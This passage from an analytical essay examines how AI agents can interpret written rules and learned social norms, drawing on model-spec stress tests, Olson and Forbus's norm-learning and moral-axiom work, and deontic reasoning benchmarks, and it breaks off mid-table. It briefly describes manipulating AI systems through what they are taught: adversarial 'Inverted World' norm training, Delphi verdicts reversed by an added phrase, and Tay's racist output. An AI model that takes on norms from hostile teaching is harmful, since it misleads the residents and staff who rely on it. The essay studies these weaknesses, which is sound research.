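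A fairer test would have at least two people formalise the text independently, report how well they agree, and compare the system with that figure. Zeni and colleagues tested GaiusT this way on marking up the HIPAA rule, and it scored almost as well against the experts as the experts did against one another. It would also help to compare the rules' conclusions in individual cases, as Vernie and Grabmair do. The care home has an advantage over a parliament because its manager wrote the rule and can say which reading she wants.

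### AI developers' written principles

Companies that develop language models also write rules in English and rely on readers to apply them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then judges which of two answers follows a principle better. Those judgments become training data, so an ambiguous principle can make the training inconsistent.

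For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph that promises the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The researchers gave three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the whole Model Spec and asked them whether answers by five OpenAI models complied with it. Any two of the three gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.42 out of 1. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the three models interpreting the principles differently.

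The choice of judge mattered a great deal in the hardest cases, the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most. All five models failed to comply in 9.7% of these cases when judged by majority vote, and in 49.4% when a single judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues treat cases where all five models fail as a sign of defects in the document. That seems plausible for some cases, and they did find direct contradictions between principles. However, the five models come from one company and probably share much of their training, so they could also share a fault unrelated to the wording. Disagreement among the judges is more direct evidence of ambiguity, though careless judging would also increase disagreement.

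He et al. rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as requirements and asked five open models whether answers in real conversations satisfied each requirement. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. That share was above 85% for two requirements, including one to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

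Rewriting the principles probably made them harder to apply. The originals require choosing which of two answers better supports, for example, freedom and equality, which is usually possible. The new versions require judging whether a single answer supports them, and it isn't clear how to do that for a conversation about a spreadsheet. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what to do when a principle isn't relevant.

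All five models tended towards broad readings, which He and colleagues compare to interpretation by purpose. People in the experiments on rule violations tended instead to follow the text. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast is a reason to check how a model interprets a handbook before staff assume that its interpretation matches theirs.

*Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper on stated and revealed preferences in language models, notes that annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion in ranking answers when principles conflict or leave a case open. A care home that leaves its rules in English gives similar discretion to whichever model it uses, and replacing the model could change what the rules require in practice, even if nobody edits the handbook.

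### Fixed keywords and controlled English

The simplest remedy is to fix the meaning of a few words. Engineers who write internet standards have done this since 1997 using RFC 2119, which defines MUST NOT as an absolute prohibition. SHOULD NOT means that someone may have good reasons to do the thing in particular circumstances, but should weigh the consequences first. MAY means that something is optional. A 2017 update specified that the words have these meanings only in capitals.

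The capitalized keywords in "Staff MUST NOT open a resident's mail unless the resident asks them to" make the sentence a clear prohibition, not a forecast or a permission to leave the mail shut. They also preserve the difference in strength between "must" and "should", but they don't clarify what "mail" covers or whom "them" refers to. Staff may dislike being addressed in capitals, but the keywords are otherwise easy to adopt in a new handbook. In an old one, someone has to decide what the author meant by each "should".

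Controlled languages go further by restricting the grammar as well. Logical English, which Robert Kowalski of the British Nationality Act team developed with colleagues, looks like ordinary English but translates directly into a logic program. Authors declare their sentence patterns in advance and repeat nouns instead of using pronouns. In this style, the exception to the mail rule might become:

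> A member of staff may open an item of mail if the item is addressed to a resident and the resident has asked the member of staff to open the item.

This wording makes clear that a request frees only the person who received it and that the rule concerns incoming mail, but "mail" remains as vague as before. The home would need another sentence to state the ban. Almost anyone can read such text, but writing it takes training, and whoever rewrites an existing rule must make all the interpretive choices that a programmer would otherwise make.

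Software can help authors notice ambiguities while they write. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office has worked on a way for drafters to mark the logical structure of a provision so that a machine can read it. This takes the drafters' time and doesn't clarify laws already in force. Some ambiguity is deliberate. Legislators who can't agree may choose words that each side can accept, and a manager may write "within a reasonable time" because she wants the nurse on duty to decide. Making such a phrase precise removes a choice that its author meant to leave open.

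### Several readings, or a question to the author

A designer can also keep every plausible reading and let the agent act only when all of them allow it. With the two versions of "them", the agent would open a letter only if the resident had asked the agent itself. This is safe but slightly inconvenient. The method becomes impractical with longer texts, because ten sentences with two readings each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. It can also fail for obligations. If one reading requires the agent to deliver a letter at once and another requires it to wait for the nurse, no action satisfies both.

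An agent can avoid guessing what a rule means by asking its author. In the copyright experiment, the coders marked vague terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment" with an asterisk and a note that a person had to interpret them. For a statute, there may be nobody to ask in advance, since Australian courts rule only on actual disputes. The care home's manager is easier to reach, but she isn't available at night, and she may not have an opinion about pharmacy leaflets until she is asked. Her answers also need to go into the handbook so that the agent doesn't follow rulings the rest of the staff have never seen.

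For a home of this size, the best combination is probably a page of definitions, fixed keywords, and questions to the manager about any remaining ambiguity. This would take her a few hours, plus occasional interruptions to answer questions.

### Rules of interpretation from law

Courts limit disagreement with conventions about how to read a text, and He and colleagues tried giving such conventions to language models. They wrote 12 instructions, including one to read rules narrowly and one to read them broadly, and measured disagreement with entropy. If *p*(*y*) is the share of judges who give verdict *y*, the disagreement about a case is:

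- D = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

The entropy D is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. On the five principles with the most disagreement, judges given no instruction had the highest or nearly the highest average entropy. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on a principle about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the one about humanity's benefit.

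Allowing fewer ways of reading a rule can increase entropy, although He and colleagues reason that it can't. If nine of ten readers forbid opening a leaflet and one allows it, D is 0.47, but if only the dissenter and one other reader remain, D rises to 1. Legal conventions can also conflict. The American jurist Karl Llewellyn showed in 1950 that many of the courts' maxims of interpretation had a counterpart that supported the opposite result. A designer therefore has to choose the instruction as well as the rule, and an instruction that makes the judges agree may lead them to the wrong answer.

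The same study proposes rewriting a rule until different readers apply it in the same way. Formally, the aim is to find the set of rules C that minimises

- max over cases *s* of D(*s*, C) + λ × Ω(C)

where D(*s*, C) is the disagreement about case *s* under those rules, Ω is a penalty for undesirable features such as length or a large departure from the original wording, and λ is the weight of that penalty. He and colleagues report that their version of this procedure made judgments significantly more consistent. But neither term directly measures whether the new rule still means what its author intended. "Staff may never open a resident's mail" is short, close to the original wording and very easy to apply consistently. It would also leave a blind resident with nobody to read her letters to her.

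## Learning social norms from what people say

Much of what a care home expects of its staff is not written in the handbook. A carer tells a new colleague not to sit in Mr Doyle's chair, a daughter mentions that people never phone after nine, and somebody remarks that everyone opens the residents' letters anyway. An agent that could learn from such remarks would need fewer written rules. But speakers contradict one another, and some of the practices they describe are bad habits.

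### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of, from descriptive norms, which concern what most people do. Both influence behaviour. Olson and Forbus cite an experiment by Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in which people littered more in places that were already littered. They could see that others had littered there, but presumably didn't conclude that littering was right.

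If carers often open residents' letters, an agent can use that fact to predict what a carer will do next, but it shouldn't treat the habit as permission. Olson and Forbus therefore store each norm in a frame, a record with labelled slots, and give evaluation and prevalence a slot each. Suppose the manager says "You must not open residents' letters" and a carer says "People here often open residents' letters". The frame would then look roughly like this:

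```
behaviour:   opening a resident's letter
context:     the care home
evaluation:  impermissible
prevalence:  often
```

The evaluation can be obligatory, optional (neither required nor prohibited) or impermissible. "Permissible" covers the first two. Prevalence has five values, from "never" to "continuously". A frame needs a behaviour and an evaluation, a prevalence or both, but the context can be left empty.

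Under the system's definitions, a frame is an injunctive norm only if its evaluation is obligatory or impermissible, and a descriptive norm only if the behaviour happens often or continuously. "You may eat on the bus" therefore produces a frame but no norm. "People never eat on the bus" doesn't meet the definition of a descriptive norm either, although the same paper uses it as an example of one.

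### From a remark to a frame

The system of 2021 builds a frame in three steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into logical statements, using terms from a large knowledge base of everyday actions and places. If a word has several meanings, the parser keeps them all for the time being.
2. Hand-written rules work out what the speaker is doing, which is either telling people how to behave or reporting how they behave. The rules use abduction, meaning that they assume an explanation and then look for evidence of it. A speaker who is stating a norm should provide an evaluation or a frequency, a behaviour, and perhaps a place. Meanings that don't fit these expectations drop out.
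3. A further rule writes the results into a frame. If the speaker named no place, it enters the most general location in the knowledge base.

In "Do not eat on the bus", the behaviour is eating, the context is the bus, and the evaluation is "impermissible" because the command is negated. If the system already has a frame for eating on the bus, it adds the sentence to that frame as evidence. Otherwise it starts a new frame.

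"Should", "must", "ought to" and plain commands mark an action as obligatory, and their negatives mark it as impermissible. "Can" and "may" mark it as optional, on the grounds that a speaker who meant something stronger would have said so. The published list has no entry for "may not", so it wouldn't cover the care home's rule about mail. The rule's exception wouldn't fit either, because the context slot in this version holds a kind of place and can't hold a request.

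### Five opinions about eating on a bus

Olson and Forbus imagine an agent that receives five opinions about eating on a bus. The driver tells it that it may eat, two friends tell it not to, a stranger advises it to eat, and a sign permits eating. The system combines these opinions using Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability in which evidence can support a set of answers as well as a single answer.

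Each statement distributes a total weight of 1, called its mass. The speaker's own answer gets 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the whole set {obligatory, optional, impermissible}, which represents not knowing. Dempster's rule then combines two sources, *m*₁ and *m*₂:

- *m*(C) = Σ *m*₁(A) × *m*₂(B) / (1 − K), summing over every A and B whose overlap is exactly C
- K = Σ *m*₁(A) × *m*₂(B), summing over every A and B with no overlap

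K is the conflict between the sources. The rule throws it away and scales up the rest so that the total is 1 again. For the driver and the first friend, "optional" gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, "impermissible" also gets 0.09, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 stays uncommitted. The other 0.81 is conflict. Dividing by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 gives the second row of the table, and repeating the procedure gives the others:

| After hearing from | Optional | Impermissible | Obligatory | Uncommitted |
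|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver (may eat) | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| First friend (should not) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Second friend (do not) | 0.083 | 0.908 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Stranger (should) | 0.076 | 0.839 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Sign (can eat) | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

The mass on a single answer is the system's belief in it. Adding the uncommitted mass gives the answer's plausibility, the most support it could have. For "optional", the final interval runs from 0.476 to 0.481. The system accepts an answer if the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9, so after five opinions it accepts neither "optional" nor "impermissible". (The paper prints rounded intervals that mostly agree with this arithmetic, but its upper end for "obligatory" is 0.043, which should be about 0.048.)

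That result seems sensible given the conflicting statements, but the earlier rows are less reassuring. After the driver's remark, the midpoint for "optional" is 0.95, so a single sentence from anyone is enough. After the second friend speaks, the midpoint for "impermissible" is 0.91, so a two-to-one majority is also enough. Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent, and the two friends may well have picked up the opinion from each other.

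The final numbers also don't show how much the speakers disagreed. Without rescaling, 99.8% of the mass would be in conflict, and the last row is based entirely on the other 0.2%. It is more likely that the speakers had different buses in mind, or that one of them was joking, than that opinion is evenly split. The narrow interval makes the even split look precisely known. A designer would do well to have the agent check K and ask somebody when K is high.

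The result also depends heavily on how the system interprets "may". If it had taken the driver and the sign to mean "permissible", which includes "obligatory", their two permissions would no longer contradict the stranger's odd advice, and that advice alone would determine the result. The same five statements would then give a belief of 0.82 that eating on the bus is obligatory and only 0.09 that it is prohibited.

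### How the system performed

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that state norms, half injunctive and half descriptive. They wrote some themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. Another 135 sentences, which stated no norm, came from simplified Wikipedia articles and from short stories written to resemble the norms, such as "Karli yelled in the library".

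The system built a frame for each of the 100 norm sentences and wrongly built frames for four of the other sentences. Precision was therefore 100/104 = 0.96, recall was 1, and F1 was 0.98. The researchers then asked it 94 questions about what it had learned, such as how often people sing at recitals, and it answered all of them correctly.

Both results are weaker than they look. The researchers made sure the test sentences included every modal and frequency pattern their rules covered, and the questions asked only about norms from those same sentences. So the test shows that the system can store and retrieve a norm, but not that it would understand what a carer says. Where two sentences conflicted, the researchers asked a question with an answer that both supported. For example, when one sentence was that people should eat in the kitchen and another that they can eat there, the correct answer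 was "permissible".

In a 2025 thesis, Olson retested a revised parser on 105 sentences, 50 of which stated norms. It found 48 of them and wrongly marked two other sentences as norms, including "Jack was reading on the airplane". In a manual check, all 48 frames had the right meaning. That accuracy depended partly on scores entered by hand, which made the parser favour, for instance, having a meal over merely eating. Without those scores it found all 50 norms but got some of their meanings wrong. The parser also generalised over people, so "Karli should not eat in the library" would become a norm for everyone.

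The revised frames can hold much richer conditions and can grow during a conversation. In one example, a woman tells the agent not to cook peppers with a plastic spatula, then later adds that she doesn't mind if her baby son is asleep. The thesis enters "her son is asleep" in the context slot and leaves the evaluation at "impermissible". But a norm in this system applies when its context is true, so the frame prohibits the cooking exactly when she allowed it. For the same reason, the exception to the mail rule would need a separate permission.

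### Reliable speakers and changes of mind

In the bus example, the driver is given no more weight than a stranger, even though the driver may have some authority over the bus. In 2024, Olson and Forbus developed a theory, which Olson includes in the thesis, that gives each statement its own reliability, meaning the probability that the speaker believes what she is saying.

Suppose you visit an unfamiliar town. A friend whispers in the library that people there don't have to wear shoes in public. Later a barista whose boss has just scolded him yells at a customer to put on his shoes. You rate the friend's remark at 0.9 and the barista's at 0.3. "Don't have to" supports the set {optional, impermissible}, so the calculation goes:

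- not obligatory: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- obligatory: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03
- uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07
- conflict: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

Dividing the first three by 0.73 gives a belief of 0.863 and a plausibility of 0.959 that the townspeople don't consider shoes obligatory. The midpoint is just above 0.9, so the agent accepts this as the town's norm, but it still can't tell whether shoes are optional or banned.

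The theory sets conditions that any method of combining such statements should meet. The order of the statements shouldn't matter, counting the same statement twice shouldn't add anything, and no speaker should be able to completely override another. To satisfy the last condition, the agent never treats any statement as certain.

These conditions suit a survey of opinion better than a workplace. If order doesn't matter, a rule that the manager withdrew last year counts as much as the one that replaced it. Although an agent isn't allowed to count one remark twice, a persistent speaker can still make the same point in ten separate conversations. Olson suggests that the agent may need to use only each person's latest statement, which would help with both problems.

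The source of the reliabilities is also unclear. The thesis proposes that a listener estimates how truthful she would be in the speaker's position. People can do that, at least roughly, but an artificial agent has never been scolded by a boss, and the thesis acknowledges that this leaves it without a starting point.

For a single speaker, the thesis uses a different method, in which later instructions can add exceptions to earlier ones. Olson and Roberto Salas-Damian tested it with SocialBot, a program that remembers people's likes and dislikes and shares them only as each person allows. SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 artificial dialogues. In one of them, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids the program to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected answer is that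 the program can't say. Many people would take Plato's second instruction as an exception for juice, so a program can give every expected answer and still misunderstand what a speaker meant. Wrongly refusing to share is at least safer than wrongly sharing. This method seems more suitable than a poll of the home for Mrs Hale's letters, where her own instructions matter most.

### Judgments by the hundred thousand

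Hand-written rules cover only a small part of what people say. Other researchers collected judgments on a much larger scale and trained language models on them. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 "rules of thumb", such as that running a blender at five in the morning is rude. Crowd workers wrote them in response to everyday situations, many from online forums, and labelled them for features such as social pressure and legality.

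A rule of thumb gives little information about when it applies, and a small change in the situation can reverse a norm. For example, a carer in a care home may sit on a resident's bed to help her dress, but should not eat lunch there. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by tying each of about 155,000 norms to a setting, people's roles and other details.

In 2021, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgments, many derived from *Social Chemistry 101*. It answered moral questions in free text, and human evaluators accepted about 92% of its answers. Users of the public demonstration soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everyone happy" could reverse a verdict. A revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in a journal in January 2025.

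By then, general-purpose language models had made special training of this kind less necessary. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI models exceed individual human accuracy in predicting everyday social norms*, asked models to predict how appropriate people would find behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any individual participant did. This is impressive, but the participants were giving their own views and had no reason to aim for the average. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. A model that predicts a norm correctly when asked won't necessarily apply it unprompted. In the 2026 test by Abrams and colleagues, models interpreted ambiguous requests far better when given a list of the relevant norms.

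### Whether common opinion can make an agent ethical

Talat, Blix and colleagues responded to Delphi within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They objected that an average of annotators' opinions is not a moral judgment, and that a program which answers "it's wrong" is passing judgment whatever its designers call it. They also argued that it matters whose opinions are averaged, and that nobody can hold the program accountable for its verdicts.

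Delphi's designers replied that their work was descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right, rather than prescriptive ethics, the study of what is right. They cited the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that moral theory could begin from the considered judgments of competent people. The reply is a good defence of Delphi as a study of opinion, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to connect such a model to an agent, because knowing what the carers think about opening letters doesn't give the agent a reason to act as they think it should.

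Olson and Forbus acknowledged in 2021 that their system couldn't criticise the norms it learned. Olson (2022) argued from this limitation, in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, that purely bottom-up learners, which take all their norms from other people, can be right only by luck. One example is Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because it had started posting racist and misogynistic messages.

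The thesis states the argument more fully. It borrows a story from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard about Gullible Joe, who believes whatever his friends tell him. They tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese, and by coincidence it is. Joe's belief is true, but he doesn't know that the moon is made of cheese, because he would have believed it anyway. A scientist who had tested the moon with instruments would know. For norms, the argument runs as follows:

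1. Suppose that harming people really is wrong, and that an agent has learned this entirely from what its teachers said.
2. The teachers could easily have said the opposite. They might have been trolls, or joking, or too tired to label the examples correctly.
3. The agent would then have learned the opposite, by exactly the same method.
4. So its true belief was a matter of luck, and it doesn't know that harming people is wrong.

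An agent can't observe that something ought not to happen, though with a camera it can, at least in principle, check a claim about the moon. Olson concludes that a norm can be justified only by a more basic norm, and that the chain has to end in moral axioms, which an agent accepts without proof.

The first step assumes that some moral norms are true whatever anyone believes, and the thesis doesn't try to persuade readers who reject that. For those who accept it, the second step is the weak point. It is plausible for a chatbot that learns from whoever talks to it, or for an agent with three teachers, but much less plausible for a model trained on the writing of millions of people, who couldn't easily all have said that murder is fine. But large numbers don't protect an agent against errors that most people share, and people have widely approved of some terrible things. Children also learn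 most of their morality from others, so the argument may show that they lack moral knowledge too, unless they later work out reasons of their own.

### Moral axioms as a filter

In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) gave their system five axioms. Four prohibit harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, acting unfairly and blocking access to resources. The fifth makes helping others obligatory.

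Suppose people keep telling the system that kicking dogs is good. Its knowledge base contains the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one. It can therefore derive from the first axiom that kicking a dog is prohibited, and this result overrides any number of statements to the contrary. If the axioms yield no verdict on an act, the system adopts whatever people have taught it. (The definition in the thesis is less careful. It checks only whether the axioms support the same evaluation that people gave, so taken literally it would let the agent regard kicking a dog as both prohibited and obligatory.)

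The test drew on questionnaires that psychologists use to find out whether children distinguish morality from convention. Children typically say that hitting would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, but that a school rule would no longer apply. Olson and Forbus took descriptions of bad behaviour from these studies and created an "Inverted World" in which every evaluation was reversed, so that people should hit one another and eat with their fingers. They trained the system on these reversed norms, with and without the axioms:

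| Cases | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases that depend on a prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral cases that depend on the duty to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Conventions, where "correct" means adopting the reversed norm | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The one convention that the system refused to adopt was talking back to a teacher, which its knowledge base linked to harm.

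Prohibitions and duties behave differently because of the inheritance rule of standard deontic logic, which extends a duty from a specific act to more general ones, but a prohibition from a general act to more specific ones. A general ban on harm therefore covers every particular way of harming. A general duty to help implies only more general duties, such as a duty to do something that affects other people, and not a duty to help an injured man. The system would therefore accept advice not to help somebody who is hurt, which is an alarming gap for an agent in a care home. Olson and Forbus suggest replacing the duty to help with more specific duties, but people would have to write each of these by hand, which learning from speech was supposed to avoid.

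The perfect score on prohibitions should also be discounted somewhat, because the researchers added missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand. Where the psychological studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, they chose the label that matched their axioms. Olson reports that the version in the thesis, which has two further axioms against lying and breaking agreements, needed 120 extra facts and 20 extra rules. One of these rules classifies banishing someone because of a disability as discrimination. The experiment shows that axioms can block bad teaching once somebody has connected them to the acts in question, but it provides little evidence about acts that nobody had thought of.

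Opening another person's letter could easily be such an act. None of the seven axioms mentions privacy. If the whole staff told the agent that it was fine to open residents' mail, it would agree, unless its designer had already classified doing so as an attack on their freedom.

### Who chooses the axioms

Olson raises the objection that the axioms also come from people, so the method gives the programmers' opinions a higher status than everyone else's. This resembles the view that an act is right because God commands it, with programmers in the role of God. Olson replies that the axioms should be few and very abstract, so that they depend less on any one society. The thesis adds that the people who write them should choose principles behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know their own place in society. Olson concedes that this may not fully answer the objection.

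People agree more easily on abstract axioms, but much of the disagreement then shifts to the background facts. Kicking a dog is prohibited, for example, because the knowledge base classifies dogs as agents. If it also classified fish as agents, the AI would have to treat fishing as prohibited. Whoever fills in the knowledge base is therefore deciding a large question in animal ethics, probably without realizing it.

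Olson and Forbus give another example, a Brahmin belief that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. They want their theory to reject this belief, though it could accept the rule as a convention. The believers and the researchers disagree about whether the soul is harmed, but they could share the same axiom against harm. The system reaches the researchers' conclusion because they wrote its facts. Staff in a home with residents of several religions would want to know whose beliefs the system was given as facts.

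Axioms can still be useful for a short list of acts that no instruction should justify, such as hitting a resident. A home could take much of that list from the law and discuss the rest with residents and families, which would make it better justified than a list based on a programmer's intuition. Even this list needs exceptions for medical care, because a surgeon has to cut a patient to cure her. Olson and Forbus find the resulting contradiction helpful, since it marks a dilemma that a person may need to resolve.

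Most of a home's norms get their force from the authority of the person who sets them, not from a moral axiom or from popularity. The manager can forbid staff to open residents' mail because she is responsible for running the home, and Mrs Hale can allow it for her own letters because they are hers. If nine carers tell the agent that opening letters is fine, it learns only what those carers think. So an agent needs to record who said each thing and what that person is entitled to decide. The 2021 system stores each statement as a separate event that can include the speaker, and Olson and Forbus point out that a designer could use this to let one instruction outweigh any amount of observed behaviour. However, they gave every statement a weight of 0.9, and they didn't test in any later experiment whether an agent can tell a manager's instruction from a visitor's.

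## Applying written rules to cases

The assistant agent hands Mrs Hale a sealed letter. She gives it back and says, "Oh, what do they want now?" The agent has to decide whether she has asked it to open the letter. A designer can give a language model the handbook and the conversation and let it answer directly. Alternatively, the model can write the rules and facts as a program, and a solver (software that works out what follows from them) computes the verdict.

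The best argument for direct answers is that rules contain words such as "asks" and "mail", and whether they apply depends on details nobody listed in advance. A model can take into account that Mrs Hale has poor eyesight and said much the same yesterday before she asked for her letter. A solver can't start until it is given a truth value for asked(agent, letter). The best argument for a program is that the same rules and facts always give the same verdict, and the manager can see which rule produced it. If the verdict is wrong, she can have that rule corrected and earlier cases rerun. A model's explanation of its own answer is less useful to her because she can't tell whether the answer depended on it.

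### Eleven basic inferences

A model that answers directly has to get elementary inferences right. Ozeki and colleagues wrote 640 short problems in eleven patterns, each asking whether one sentence follows from another. The content was sensible (eating breakfast), contrary to common sense ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") or nonsense (an obligation to "flibbertigibbet"). The expected answers came from standard deontic logic, except in the three patterns with "or", where they came from intuition and models had to accept the free choice inference and reject Ross's.

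| Model | No examples | One example per pattern | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 97.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.8% | 94.1% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 | 82.5% | 80.9% | 78.6% |

The examples showed the models the expected answer to each pattern, which makes the 97% less impressive. One example was Ross's inference about mailing or burning a letter, with the answer that it doesn't follow. The scores without examples are a better guide to what the models would do with a handbook.

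Most of the models did best on sensible content. GPT-4o scored 94% on sensible problems, 87% on nonsense problems and 72% on problems that contradict common sense. Part of the gap arises because the sensible problems included none of Ross's inferences, but even with those inferences excluded, GPT-4o scored only 77% on the problems that contradict common sense. The gap matters for house rules that look odd to outsiders, such as a ban on sitting in a particular chair.

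The next table gives the share of problems in which each model accepted an inference when it had no examples. (The detailed results in the paper appear to swap the two free choice patterns, so these figures follow its text and printed examples.)

| Inference | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory, so permitted | 57% | 38% | 82% | 38% | 68% |
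| Not permitted, so not obligatory | 100% | 82% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Not permitted, so obligatory not to | 72% | 77% | 85% | 93% | 67% |
| May do A or B, so may do A | 90% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| May do A, so may do A or B | 43% | 53% | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| Must do A, so must do A or B | 60% | 50% | 90% | 48% | 33% |

The top two inferences are contrapositives, which means they are equivalent, as "if *p*, then *q*" is to "if not *q*, then not *p*". A consistent reasoner would accept both or neither, but GPT-4o accepted one every time and the other just over half the time. Ozeki and colleagues attribute many of the rejections to wording. For example, GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health", because "can choose to" suggests that doing so is optional.

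That refusal is sensible, because "can choose to" suggests that an act is optional, as "you may" does in ordinary speech. But the inconsistency remains, because both inferences hold if "permitted" means "not prohibited", and both fail if it means "optional", since an obligatory act isn't optional. "Can choose to" was also only one of the test's five phrases for permission, so it probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's refusals.

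The third inference applies the definition of a prohibition. For example, it goes from "You are not permitted to litter" to "It is mandatory not to litter". GPT-4o accepted it in 72% of cases, but in only 32% when asked to reason step by step. A model that doesn't accept this inference could misapply the rule about mail even if it interprets "may not" correctly.

Negation also caused errors in two-premise arguments. GPT-4o was always right when a rule's condition held and the question was whether the duty followed. It did much worse on arguments like "If Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments. She isn't a first-year student, so she doesn't have to submit them." The conclusion doesn't follow, because another rule could require assignments from Mia. The mistake does little harm if the model was given the whole handbook and no other rule applies, but it is dangerous if the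 model was given only one page.

The models followed neither standard deontic logic nor intuition on the patterns with "or". Most accepted the free choice inference, which the logic rejects, and GPT-4o accepted Ross's inference more than half the time. Llama-3.3-70B accepted both free choice patterns every time, and chaining those two patterns leads to permission explosion, in which one permission makes every act permitted. Each answer came from a separate prompt, so the model never drew that conclusion, but an agent that reasons in several steps might.

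A newer test covers the reverse skill, finding the facts that could reveal a violation. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wason's selection task, in which a person sees one side of four cards and picks which to turn over to check a rule. One rule was that if it is sunny, the guard is obliged to unlock the door. The right cards are "Sunny" and "Guard leaving", but only three of nine open models picked them. Three others picked "Sunny" and "Guard unlocking the door", which repeat the words of the rule but leave out the guard who may have broken it. The paper presents this case as an example of an error, so it doesn't indicate how often models fail. The "Guard leaving" card is also a little unfair, since a guard can unlock a door and then leave.

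### Taxes, baggage, immigration and housing

Real rules are longer than one sentence. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that each supply the relevant rules and the facts of a case. Some require calculating an amount, such as the federal income tax a person owes or the fee for an airline passenger's bags. Others have two possible answers and involve deciding whether a claim about tax follows from the statute, whether an immigration appeal succeeded, or how to answer a housing question under a state's law. Housing accounts for 5,314 of the tasks.

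Every task comes with a reference program in Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the reference programs, and the researchers kept only those that ran without errors and gave the right answer. People checked a sample. The programs are therefore useful for training but weak as a gold standard of interpretation, because a program that misreads a housing law still has an even chance of printing the right "yes" or "no".

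The published comparison uses 251 hard tasks. Models either answered directly, wrote a Prolog program from the rules and facts, or did so after seeing worked examples. Scores for amounts are percentages correct to within a dollar, and the others are macro F1:

| Model and method | Tax owed | Baggage fees | Tax claims | Immigration | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 15.9 | 28.4 | 54.0 | 71.5 | 18.4 |
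| GPT-5.1, program | 44.0 | 40.2 | 20.2 | 65.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.1, program with examples | 33.1 | 52.3 | 28.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 41.2 | 6.2 | 70.0 | 7.2 | 32.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, program | 21.9 | 5.7 | 43.9 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, program with examples | 21.6 | 85.8 | 28.7 | 63.1 | 42.9 |

Neither applying the rules directly nor translating them into programs is better overall. In calculating tax owed, programs helped GPT-5.1 but hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven of the eight general-purpose models judged tax claims better without programs, while all eight did better with them on housing. Programs helped most clearly on baggage fees, but mostly when models were given worked examples. GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, scored 26% without examples and 95.5% with them. Every baggage case uses the same airline policy, so a worked example already contains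 much of the translation the model needs.

The selection of hard tasks also biases the comparison against programs. A task became a candidate if at least one of six programs by o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed on it, and people then removed ambiguous cases. Nobody selected tasks because direct answers had failed on them. This selection may also explain why all the housing scores are below the roughly 50 that coin-flipping would earn. The samples are also small, so GPT-5.1's score of 44.0 for tax owed has a 95% confidence interval from about 28 to 60.

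Training a model on the reference programs helped more on some tasks than on others. Qwen2.5-32B's score on baggage fees rose from 16% to 60% after it was trained and given worked examples, but its score on tax owed never reached 10%.

### What went wrong in the programs

Dou and colleagues compared faulty programs with the reference ones, for cases in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. Without worked examples, the errors were:

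| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong arithmetic or threshold | Programming bug |
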